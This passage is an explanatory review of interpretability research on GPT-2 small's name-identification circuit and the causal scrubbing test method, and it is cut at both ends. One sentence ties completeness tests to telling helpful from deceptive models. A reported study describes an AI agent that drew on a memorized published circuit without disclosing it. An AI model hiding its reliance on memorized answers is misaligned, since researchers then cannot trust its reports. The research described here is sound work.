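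The experiments so far show that individual heads do roughly what their names suggest, but not that the 26 heads together are the mechanism, or all of it. To check that, the team defined three tests that all use one measurement, *F*, the average logit difference on the two-name sentences. *M* is the whole model and *C* is the circuit. To compute *F*(*C*), the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences and left all the MLPs running.

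**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs like the model. The gap

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56. An appendix table implies a lower score for the intact circuit, 2.62, which would be 74%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. *F* is also an average over sentences, so a circuit that scored too high on some and too low on others could still look faithful.

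**Completeness** asks whether the circuit leaves anything out. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should react alike to the same damage. The paper gives the example of a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model carries on with the other one, and the gap becomes large.

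**Minimality** asks whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. For each head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other heads for which

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

is large. The set *K* is there because of spares. In the model with two mechanisms, removing one part of one mechanism changes nothing, since the other takes over. The part's importance shows only once the other mechanism is gone.

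The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads only just did. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. In the appendix, the effects range from about 1%, for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, to about 37%, for duplicate token head 0.1. The test is fairly lenient because it counts a change in either direction. Name mover 9.6 passed even though removing it, with 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, improved the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. A good minimality score therefore shows that a head affects the result, but doesn't establish that it does the job its label describes.

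Completeness was harder. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, far too many to check, so the team sampled them. It tried ten random subsets, and it tried removing each class of heads as a whole. In both cases the circuit and the model stayed close together. Then it searched for trouble deliberately, building up each set one head at a time and choosing the heads to make the incompleteness score as large as possible. This search found sets with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the entire effect that the circuit was supposed to explain. (That it matches the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

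One of those sets consists of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. Most of the sets mixed classes of heads like this, and the team couldn't say what the sets had in common or what the circuit was missing. This was a serious gap because the completeness test is meant to detect a hidden second mechanism, and Redwood hoped to tell a helpful model from a deceptive one.

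### Why a simpler circuit scored just as well

The team also tested a version of the circuit with half as many heads. It kept the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. It had no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

Adding 13 heads that do affect the model made the circuit look slightly less faithful. The backup heads are easy to explain, because they do little while the name movers are working, and a faithfulness test leaves the name movers working.

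The rest is probably due to errors canceling. Negative name movers lower the logit difference, so omitting them makes a circuit score too high, while omitting helpful heads makes it score too low. In the appendix figures, removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its score to 4.07, well above the model's own 3.56, and then removing induction head 5.9 as well lowers it to 3.33. The simpler circuit omits heads of both kinds and scores close to the model.

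The difference between the two circuits appeared in the completeness tests. When the team removed the same random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better. Without its name movers, for example, the model still has its backups, while the simpler circuit has no heads that can take over. The full circuit, with its extra heads, matched the model much more closely on these tests. But when the team searched for the sets whose removal made circuit and model differ most, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

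A high faithfulness score alone is weak evidence that a circuit is correct. Two circuits, one twice the size of the other, both passed the faithfulness test, and the one that left out known parts of the mechanism passed by a wider margin.

### Sentences built to fool the model

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. The team inserted a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two parts of the example. Mary is still the right answer, but both names appear twice.

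The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the originals, and the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so that John appeared three times and Mary once, the error rate was 0.4% and the mean logit difference was 3.64, slightly higher than in the originals. Adding a sentence therefore did not cause the errors by itself.

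This was a real prediction and it came true, but it supports the circuit only modestly, because one could make it just from the idea that repetition matters. The team conceded that someone could have found the same sentences without knowing the circuit, given enough effort.

The result also shows a limit of the recipe, because "remove any name that appears twice", taken literally, would remove both names here and leave no answer. The model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of the passages. The team saw that the S-inhibition heads were attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which couldn't happen in the sentences used to find the circuit. The team had no full explanation of what the model was doing instead.

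### What the authors did not understand

The largest omission was the MLPs. The team studied only attention heads because heads alone move information between positions, and it left the MLPs intact in every test of the circuit. In a preliminary check, removing any single MLP after the first did little harm. Removing the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference, meaning the model now favored the wrong name. Removing all the others together also reversed it, bringing the difference down to −1.1. So the later MLPs together do something essential that the circuit doesn't include.

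The team only partly explained several of the heads. It didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". It said it hadn't had time to examine the weights of the duplicate token heads to confirm that they detect a match between two tokens, or to do the equivalent check on the induction heads. It also didn't know the effect of layer normalization, a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before each component.

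Another problem, hidden by the averages, was that the logit difference varied from sentence to sentence by about 40% (one standard deviation). The team had no good explanation for this, but suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, or that the meaning of the object matters, since a dog is a plausible recipient after "decided to give a bone to". The circuit the team found may be just the one that was most active across the whole set of sentences.

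In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, recorded with Wang, Conmy and Variengien, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". The walkthrough comes with a list of follow-up problems. Variengien's include how the heads encode location, what the MLPs do, and what happens in the passages that fool the model. Conmy was already investigating the backup heads.

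It was also unclear how far the circuit would carry over to other models. According to Conmy, GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task through a combination of MLPs, the part of the network that the team had left alone. In the paper's preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, only a few heads affected the output directly, as in GPT-2 small, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

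## What later researchers found when they tested the name circuit again

Later work mostly supports the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the circuit's heads, and their claim that the S-inhibition heads pass along a location. But the rule "remove any name that appears twice" doesn't describe what GPT-2 small does when both names repeat. The 87% faithfulness score is correct for the test that produced it, but other reasonable tests give very different scores. The circuit also includes connections it doesn't need. Researchers have since largely explained the negative name movers and partly explained the backup heads, the two puzzles the team left open.

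### How far the faithfulness score moves

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. Like the original team, they scored the circuit by dividing its logit difference by the model's. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name by a larger margin than the model does, and a negative score means it gives the wrong name a higher logit.

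The original team had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed only the connections outside the circuit, and followed the token positions specified for it, the median score rose well above 100%. This worried them because this test most closely matches the original hypothesis.

Other choices also affected the scores, which fell below 0% in some setups. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when the researchers ignored the circuit's token positions. They rose as the researchers averaged over more three-name sentences, of which the original team had used about seven per template. Scores were also higher for sentences that open with the subject ("When John and Mary") than for those that open with the right answer.

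The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 2. Averaging first gives 3.5 for the model and 3 for the circuit, a score of 86%. Dividing first gives 67% and 200%, which average to 133%. The original team averaged first, and later researchers got substantially higher scores by dividing first. A few individual sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

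Part of the disagreement is about what the task includes. Zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must contain whatever supplies that information. Mean ablation over three-name sentences leaves it in place. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information and zero ablation destroys it, so the connection looks unnecessary under the first test and essential under the second, and both results are correct for the test used. The researchers also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike, so a faithfulness score from one can't be compared with a score from another.

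### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without a baseline. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provided one by comparing published circuits with random ones. The name circuit failed all three of the strict tests they began with.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the model on about half of all sentences, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. It did so on 24%.
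- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score should have no relation to the full model's. A relation remained (*p* = 0.01), so some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter more than a random addition. To find out how much random additions matter, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting 10,000 connections in them. Some of the circuit's own connections didn't stand out from these, and about 20% of them could go with little loss.

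Two circuits in compiled transformers passed every test, as expected. Of the four circuits that people had found in trained models, two came from toy models, where an induction circuit passed two tests and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The other two, the name circuit and a circuit for comparing years, came from GPT-2 small and passed none. Shi and colleagues call the tests stringent, but they didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real difference. They also used a different kind of ablation from the original team, which could have changed the outcome, given Miller's results.

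The circuit did much better on easier tests. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. When the replacement activations came from sentences with other names, removing the circuit even did more damage than removing the entire model. The researchers took this as a warning against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

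These results narrow the original minimality claim, which was about heads. All the heads have some effect, but a fair number of the connections between them have none.

### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 small does worse when both "Mary" and "John" appear twice, but they hadn't run the circuit on such passages. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the circuit. They made one type of passage by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two parts of the sentence and a second type by also adding "Mary sat on a bench", and generated 200 passages of each.

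| Passage | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

If the circuit followed the proposed algorithm, it should have failed on the longer passages, but it performed better on them than the full model.

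The test itself caused this, because mean ablation removes every path outside the circuit. The circuit's only paths into the duplicate token heads start at the second "John", so information about the second "Mary" never reaches those heads, and the difficulty disappears. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Nobody could have noticed this on the original sentences, where only one name repeats.

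Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits with the original method and found that the same heads mattered. Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's logit difference down to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. For prompts with three mentions, 20 extra connections brought it to 0.97, which the paper reports as 78%. The new circuits contain all 26 original heads and share 92% and 85% of their connections with the old one. Those percentages partly follow from the method, since the researchers started from the old circuit and only added to it, so the fresh search for important heads is better evidence of reuse.

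This partly explains the passages that had puzzled the original team. Even in the full model, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John", which would help the model predict "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, so it may help determine which repeated name to suppress, but the researchers left the details to later work.

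### A larger model and a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, where the original team's quick check had been inconclusive. They found all the main types of head. The clearest difference from GPT-2 small was in the negative name movers, which in that model lower the score of the right name. In GPT-2 medium, the negative name mover, head 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the score of the wrong name. It had a larger effect on the answer than any other head.

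The researchers then tested a task with no people in it. The prompt gives one solved example, then lists objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the color of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

When Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word ("pencil" in the color task) and later heads copy an answer from the text. The main difference is in the heads between them. In the color task, three other heads gather information about the object in question and direct the copying heads' attention toward its color, whereas the S-inhibition heads in the name task direct attention away from the repeated name. Blocking the information those three heads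 gather cut accuracy on the color task to 35%, close to guessing among three colors, while doing the same to random heads left it at about 50%.

The inhibition heads were active in the color task, but spread their attention over all the colors. The researchers forced three of them, along with head 19.1, to attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the name circuit. When the researchers changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy was 81.5%.

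The researchers supplied the information about which colors were wrong, so this wasn't a fair way to improve the model. But it's good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and copying heads is general and doesn't depend on names. The 78% overlap is less certain, because it depends on the 2% cutoff and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

### A direction that seemed to carry the location

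Researchers can also patch part of an activation by overwriting its component along one direction in activation space and leaving the rest unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) did this to look for the signal that controls which of the two opening names the name movers avoid. They used a training procedure called distributed alignment search to find the directions that worked best.

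They tried patching in two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers: the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and the inside of layer 8's MLP, where the original team had found no significant contribution. The patches came from the same sentence with the opening names swapped. In the table, 100% means the patch canceled the model's average preference for the right name, and more than 100% means it reversed that preference.

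| What the researchers patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part with no path to the answer | 13.5% | 127.5% |

(For the residual stream, the last row removes the part that the three name movers can't read.)

One direction inside the MLP appears to carry almost half the signal, yet swapping the entire MLP activation does nothing of the kind. Makelov and colleagues explain this with a toy network that turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

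0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero in a normal run. Patching a run with input 1 from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5, but the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed. The patch instead used the difference in the first number between the two runs to make the second number nonzero.

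This can happen in GPT-2 small because an MLP there has 3,072 internal numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its internal dimensions can't affect its output. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

The direction in the residual stream held up. Removing the part of it that the name movers can't read made little difference, and the S-inhibition heads do write to it. This is some of the best evidence for the original claim that those heads send a location.

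Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling the MLP result an illusion, arguing that it is a fact about the network's geometry. They showed that the third number in the toy network, which clearly carries the input, failed the same check. When they removed the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 again, but the misleading direction then passes too, so either way the check can't tell the two apart in this network.

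Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this rate is the wrong standard when several components share a signal, since one component can matter a good deal without changing the answer on its own.

A later result helps explain why the search finds such directions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the MLP direction contributes 46.7% and the whole contributes −8%, everything else in the activation must contribute about −55%. Training for the largest possible effect picks out the part that helps and leaves out the part that cancels it. In their own experiments on other tasks, they removed most of the excess by training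 toward the effect the network actually produces. By this standard, even the successful direction's effect is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole residual stream, though the direction passed for reasons other than this larger score.

### Why two heads push against the right answer

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers make the model less confident. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has one main job. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. Language models copy words from their context too readily, and the head partly corrects for this.

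In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers make the model more likely to predict "Mary". Because "Mary" is already in the text, head 10.7 attends to it and pushes that prediction back down. The head looks harmful on this task because copying gives the right answer here. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. At least for this head, that supports the original guess and gives a mechanism for it. In GPT-2 medium, a similar head, 19.1, plays a different part in the same task.

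### Why removing the name movers changes so little

Copy suppression also explains some of the backup behavior. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has less of a prediction for "Mary" to suppress, so it stops lowering that name's logit, and the logit difference recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery on this task to copy suppression. This explanation fits the original team's observation that head 10.7 switched to slightly favoring the right name once the name movers were gone.

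When later parts of a model compensate for a part that has been removed, researchers call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a larger language model and found that later layers compensated, even though the model had been trained without dropout. Dropout, the original team's explanation, may still encourage backup heads in GPT-2 small, but it can't fully explain self-repair.

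Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. Self-repair usually restored only part of the removed head's direct effect, but the amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Some of the repair came from the final layer normalization, because removing a head can shrink the residual stream, and normalization then scales up what remains. This could restore up to 30% of the lost direct effect without any other head taking over. The "backup name movers" are real, but they are one of several reasons that removing a head has little effect. Researchers still can't predict how much repair a given prompt will produce.

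### The circuit as a test case

Because the circuit is so well known, researchers use it to test new methods, including automated searches for circuits. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features that people may be able to name. In 2024, the three researchers who ran the subspace experiments compared these features with ones they had built by hand from the task's known variables. The autoencoders found interpretable features, but these were less useful than the handmade ones for controlling the model's answer.

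Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the causes of errors on 300 of these sentences. The strongest sign of failure was a feature labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when one person gave the other "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. But deleting the feature didn't help. Accuracy on the "keys" sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers generated new sentences with other random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of the "keys" sentences, but other features were usually the strongest sign of failure. The raw activations predicted failure as well as the 100 best features did.

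The effect of "the keys" is a complication for anyone who treats the objects in these sentences as interchangeable, but it isn't clear that the circuit is at fault. The researchers counted any first word other than the right name as an error, including words such as "the". This is much stricter than requiring the model to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and it helps explain why they measured 79.7% accuracy when Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3%.

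Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the task one of four in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark scores circuits separately on how well they perform the task and how closely they match the model, so a circuit that outperforms the model doesn't automatically count as a good explanation. Another part tests whether methods can locate a particular variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search did best there, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a reason for caution about such rankings, since a trained direction can score well partly because its training rewarded a large effect.

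Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an AI agent that does interpretability research. They built it from Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, gave it the heads of a published circuit without their labels, and let it design experiments to work out what each head does. A second model, GPT-5, compared its explanations with the published ones. Across six tasks the agent did fairly well, but no better overall than Claude did when given a fixed set of results and asked to answer once.

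Claude had also memorized the name circuit. When asked what it knew about the circuit, without any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and job. The answer printed in the paper correctly places all 16 name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Its two mistakes are adding heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token heads. While working on the task, Claude didn't mention recognizing it, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed the memorization.

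To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into them. Performance hardly changed until noise made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent wasn't answering from memory alone. Below 70%, it may have been relying on memory, or it may still have been able to see the pattern through the noise.

They also proposed a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They measured the effect of swapping each pair of heads in the circuit, except the backups, and used the results to score different groupings from −1 to 1. Random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's averaged 0.03. The original paper's grouping scored 0.21, which is modest but was the highest of the five human-made groupings they tested.

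## Causal scrubbing: a test for explanations of neural networks

Researchers had no agreed way to measure how good an explanation of a network is, so the name circuit's score depended heavily on which test they used. Redwood developed causal scrubbing to address this. Researchers use an explanation to work out which of the network's activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then swap those activations at random. The explanation passes if the network performs as well after the swaps as before.

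*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, November 2022) observed that, until then, researchers had mostly invented new tests for each explanation. Olsson and colleagues, for example, gave six separate lines of evidence that induction heads let a model learn from its context. Others used ablation, removing the parts they considered important and checking that performance fell. To judge such results, readers had to understand both the behavior and the explanation in depth, then decide how convincing the evidence was. Ablation also tends to show which components matter but not what information they carry.

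The team wanted a method closer to automated software testing. A researcher would state the explanation precisely, and a computer would derive the experiments from it. They hoped this would make it easier to study larger models and subtler effects, and to run bigger research teams whose members couldn't all check each other's work by hand.

### The three parts of a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing requires a hypothesis in a fixed format, built from computational graphs. A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation, with a node for each value and an arrow wherever one value feeds into another. The hypothesis has three parts:

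- ***G***, a graph of what the network computes, from its input to the quantity the researcher wants to explain, which is usually the loss.
- ***I***, a simpler graph that interprets the network. Its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- ***c***, a mapping that pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G*. If an arrow connects two nodes in *I*, an arrow must also connect their partners in *G*.

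Any node of *G* without a partner is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

The mapping doesn't specify how the network encodes a value. If a node of *I* checks whether a number is greater than 3, the researcher doesn't need to know what its partner's activation looks like when the answer is yes. The test relies only on a weaker implication, that the partner's activations should be interchangeable between two inputs with the same answer.

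Researchers can also rewrite *G* before they start, as long as the new graph gives the same output for every input. They can treat a whole attention layer as one node or give each head its own. They can also split a head's output into the part they think they can predict and a remainder, then claim that only the first part matters. This flexibility later turned out to be one of the method's main theoretical problems.

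### The swaps in a small example

The team's toy example is a network that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. Under the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D outputs true if either check succeeds. In the actual network, A and B each receive all three numbers, and D also receives input from a fourth node, C. According to the hypothesis, these extra connections are unimportant.

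The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the correct answer "true". The first number is greater than 3 in both, so swapping A's activation between them should make no difference. Swapping D's should make no difference either, since at least one check succeeds in each. But B's activations aren't interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as possible at once. To do this, it treats the network as a tree, a step the team calls "treeifying". Normally, one input feeds the whole network, and a node's output may go to several later nodes. In the tree, every path from input to output has its own copy of the input and of each node along the way. If every path gets the same input, the tree computes exactly what the network does, but a researcher can also give each path a different input. For instance,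 when one head feeds two later heads, the tree has two copies of it, which can run on different texts.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backward:

1. Pick a random reference input and keep its correct answer. Suppose it is (5, 6, 7), with the answer "true".
2. For D, pick a random input that gives D the same value under the hypothesis. At least one of its first two numbers must be greater than 3, so (8, 0, 4) will do.
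3. For A and B, pick inputs that match the one just chosen for D. A needs a first number greater than 3, as in (4, 1, 9). B needs a second number of 3 or less, as in (2, 3, 5).
4. For C, pick any input, such as (1, 2, 6).
5. Replace the numbers that shouldn't matter to A and B. A keeps the 4 but gets its other two numbers from a random input, so it might run on (4, 7, 2). B keeps the 3 and might run on (9, 3, 1).
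6. Compute D's answer from these activations, and score it against the reference input's correct answer.
7. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

By the end, no part of the network has run on (5, 6, 7). But if the hypothesis is right, A's check succeeds, B's fails, and D still outputs true.

Testing a bad hypothesis lowers the network's accuracy. Suppose a researcher had claimed that only the first number matters. The algorithm would then run B on random inputs. Whenever the first number was 3 or less, the right answer would depend entirely on the second number, but B would be reading that number from a random input. If each number is greater than 3 half the time, the network would be right in only half of these cases, and its overall accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

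Chan and colleagues proved that their procedure randomizes the inputs as much as possible while ensuring that each node of the interpretation still receives each combination of values as often as in normal runs. In the toy example, D' (the interpretation's version of D) must still receive "both checks succeed" as often as it normally would.

### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation throughout. The team considered a component unimportant if its output carries no information about the current input that the task requires. The network may still need that output to look normal, and in practice replacing it with an enormous number would wreck the network. Replacing it with an activation from a random input tests for unimportance directly, since that activation looks normal but has no connection to the current right answer.

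Zero and mean ablation can push the score in either direction, because they can supply values the network never normally produces. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that estimates a quantity and gives higher estimates when an unimportant module is held at its average. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on examples where the network's estimate was already too high, and harmful on examples where it was too low.

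Their other example is a network trained with dropout that normally uses modules 1 and 2 but switches to module 3 if module 2 is off. Setting module 2 to zero activates module 3, so performance hardly changes and module 2 looks irrelevant. Resampling leaves module 2 on but gives it the wrong information, so performance falls. The name circuit's backup heads are a similar case. Resampling still misses a contribution that is the same for every input, as in the invented network at the start.

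The method also needs a rule for which unimportant activations to swap together. By default, all the unimportant activations feeding a node come from the same random input, with a separate input for each node. If every activation had its own random input, the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn an attention layer as one node or eight. The team also wanted to preserve some of the usual relationships between activations, though it wasn't sure which ones mattered.

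### Turning the loss into a percentage

To compare hypotheses, the team converted the loss after scrubbing into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (*L*ᵣₐₙ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*ᵣₐₙ − *L*ₘ) × 100%

*L*ₘ is the loss of the untouched model and *L*ₛ is its loss after scrubbing. *L*ᵣₐₙ is its loss after a random shuffle of the correct answers, so that they have nothing to do with the inputs. In the team's first application, these were 0.0003, 0.52 and 4.30 for one hypothesis, which gives

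(4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 88%

The baseline for that score is very poor. A model that is nearly always right is also very confident, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so shuffling the model's answers produces a far higher loss than giving the base rate every time would. The model here classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and 26% of the strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573 and would score 87%.

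Chan and colleagues described the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and warned that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction. It can be negative or exceed 100%, and a score of 88% doesn't mean that a hypothesis explains 88% of what the model does.

### A small transformer that checks parentheses

The parenthesis model was a transformer with three layers of two heads each. It read strings of up to 40 parentheses, and unlike GPT-2's heads, its heads could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It was right on 99.99% of the random strings in the experiment. Redwood had already studied it by hand, so the team had a detailed explanation to test.

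A balanced string must pass two tests. It must have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a count from right to left must never include more opening than closing ones. The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second immediately, because it ends with an unclosed opening parenthesis.

In the team's explanation, head 0.0 does the counting for both tests. At each position, it attends roughly evenly to that position and everything to its right, so its output depends on *p*, the proportion of opening parentheses from there to the end. For a balanced string, *p* is exactly one half at the first parenthesis and no more than one half anywhere else. The MLPs turn these proportions into pass or fail. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the nesting test.

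The team first tested only the last step. For each reference string, it ran heads 1.0 and 2.0 on two other strings with the same count result, and head 2.1 on one with the same nesting result. Everything else that fed the output directly ran on a random string. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss.

The earlier study had suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the first parenthesis is an opening one. Adding this check to the explanation raised the score to 93%, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. But a researcher couldn't have inferred from the 88% score that a check was missing. The simple count test usually gives the same result as the stricter one, and causal scrubbing doesn't clearly penalize a claim about the wrong feature if that feature is closely correlated with the right one.

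Under the next hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 used only head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis and whether that parenthesis was an opening one. This hypothesis scored 88%. To check whether head 0.0 was necessary, the team ran it on random strings, and the score fell only to 84%. The drop supports a role for head 0.0, but most of the 88% didn't depend on it.

The team also tested how head 0.0 represents the proportion. Let *h*ₒ be the average vector that it writes for an opening parenthesis and *h*꜀ the one for a closing parenthesis. If it spreads its attention evenly, it writes *p* · *h*ₒ + (1 − *p*) · *h*꜀. The two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, so this output should lie close to a single line:

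φ(*p*) = (2*p* − 1) · (*h*ₒ − *h*꜀) / 2

The formula gives zero at *p* = ½, and the output points in opposite directions above and below that value. The team split the head's real output into φ(*p*) and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with ones from random strings. The score stayed at 88%, which is good evidence that the remainder doesn't matter much here.

The nesting test was harder to explain. The score was 77% when the team gave head 2.1 a separately drawn string for each position, with each string matching the original's pass or fail on the nesting test at that position. The head responds to a failure at any position, so a single draw that looks slightly wrong, out of up to 40, can make it reject a balanced string. The score rose to 84% when the team accounted for head 0.0's small amount of attention to earlier positions.

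| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untouched model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, and head 2.1 checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adding where head 2.1 gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
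| Adding both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The complete explanation recovered 72%. Its loss was 1.22, more than twice the 0.573 of the program that ignores the string. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The scrubbed model could therefore still tell the strings apart to some extent, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. The team's general account of the last step held up fairly well, but its account of the details was clearly incomplete.

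### Induction heads in a two-layer model

For the second application, the team returned to induction heads, using a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The team identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous token head they rely on.

In the team's example, a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", and the model should predict "ley". The model reads "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". In the standard account, the induction head at the second "urs" finds the previous token head's record at the first "ley" and copies "ley". This makes a claim about each of the induction head's three inputs:

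- **Query**, which determines what the head looks for, comes only from the current token.
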